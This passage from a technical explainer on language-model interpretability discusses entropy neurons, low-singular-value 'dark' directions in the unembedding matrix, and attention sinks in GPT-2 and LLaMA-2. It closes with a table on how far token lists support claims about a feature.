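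They also found that in GPT-2 Small, the singular values of W drop almost to zero around position 755 of 768, and that the entropy neurons' output weights lie almost entirely in the directions after that drop. The position is close to the width of 757 that Carlini and colleagues measured from the model's outputs, so the same weak directions may explain both results. Dropout during training may help produce these weak directions, since a version of Pythia 160M trained with dropout had smaller singular values than one trained without it, especially among the last ten or so.

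Stolfo and colleagues tested one of these neurons by giving GPT-2 Small sequences of 100 tokens followed by an exact copy, which makes the second half easy to predict. During the copy, they stopped the neuron from exceeding its average activation in the first half. The output's entropy fell by up to 70 per cent, so the neuron had been reducing the model's confidence. On ordinary text, the neuron slightly raised the loss when the model was right but prevented very large losses when the model was confidently wrong.

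All of these models date from early 2024 or before and have at most 7 billion parameters. The effect varies so much among them that its strength in a newer model is hard to guess.

### Weakly read directions and attention sinks

Directions that have little effect on W's output can also carry signals to later attention heads. In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) studied the 5 per cent of directions with the smallest singular values in LLaMA-2's output matrix and called them dark.

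Each head has to distribute all of its attention even when no earlier token is useful. Heads often put the spare attention on the marker at the start of the text, which researchers call an attention sink. In LLaMA-2 13B, Cancedda found that an early MLP adds a very long vector at the marker's position, almost entirely in the dark directions. The vector remains until layers near the end of the model erase it. Heads can therefore attend to this position without much effect on the next token.

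Removing the dark directions after an early layer sharply increased the model's loss. When Cancedda instead swapped these parts of the stream between texts, the sharp increase disappeared. The swap left the opening marker unchanged, because its state is the same for every text. Removing the dark directions only at the marker brought the sharp increase in loss back, so they seem to serve mainly to maintain the sink.

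The model could lose many other directions if it kept the dark ones. Removing a quarter of all directions after layer 12 raised the loss from 2.47 to 2.74. Cancedda describes this as low, but if the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct token fell by about 24 per cent. By contrast, when a filter disrupted the sink, the model often repeated itself.

Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in GPT-2 Medium that directly control the sink by making a particular head attend more to the opening marker. In the median head, the vector copied from the marker was about 1/19 as long as the average for other tokens, so this shift in attention nearly eliminates the head's output. Multiplying such a neuron's output weights by W would not reveal this effect, because the neuron acts through a later head.

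### When a token list is good evidence

A token list is most reliable in the last layers, as is a logit lens reading. The top tokens should form a clear group, and their scores should be large compared with those of other features, which a ranking alone doesn't show. Checking what fraction of a feature's direction lies along the singular vectors of W with the smallest singular values would identify many features that W maps to nearly zero.

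The right test depends on the claim.

| Claim | How far the token list supports it | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|
| The feature directly raises these logits | Well, after allowing for normalisation | Remove its direct contribution and measure the logits |
| It makes the model produce these tokens | Fairly well in late layers; a hint in earlier ones | Remove it on texts where it is naturally active, and let later layers respond |
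| These words or topics activate it | A hint | Measure its activation on new texts with and without them |
| It has no role in the output, because its scores are tiny | Hardly at all | Remove it with normalisation free to change, then fixed |
| It is a step in a particular circuit | A hint | Change it and check the later features as well as the output |

Removing a feature where it is naturally active is usually a better test than forcing it to a high value on random prompts. The war feature, for example, could raise the logit of "war" after "bidding" without making the word plausible in a recipe. But removal can understate a feature's normal effect if other parts of the model compensate, as other heads did when the Name Mover heads in GPT-2 Small were removed.
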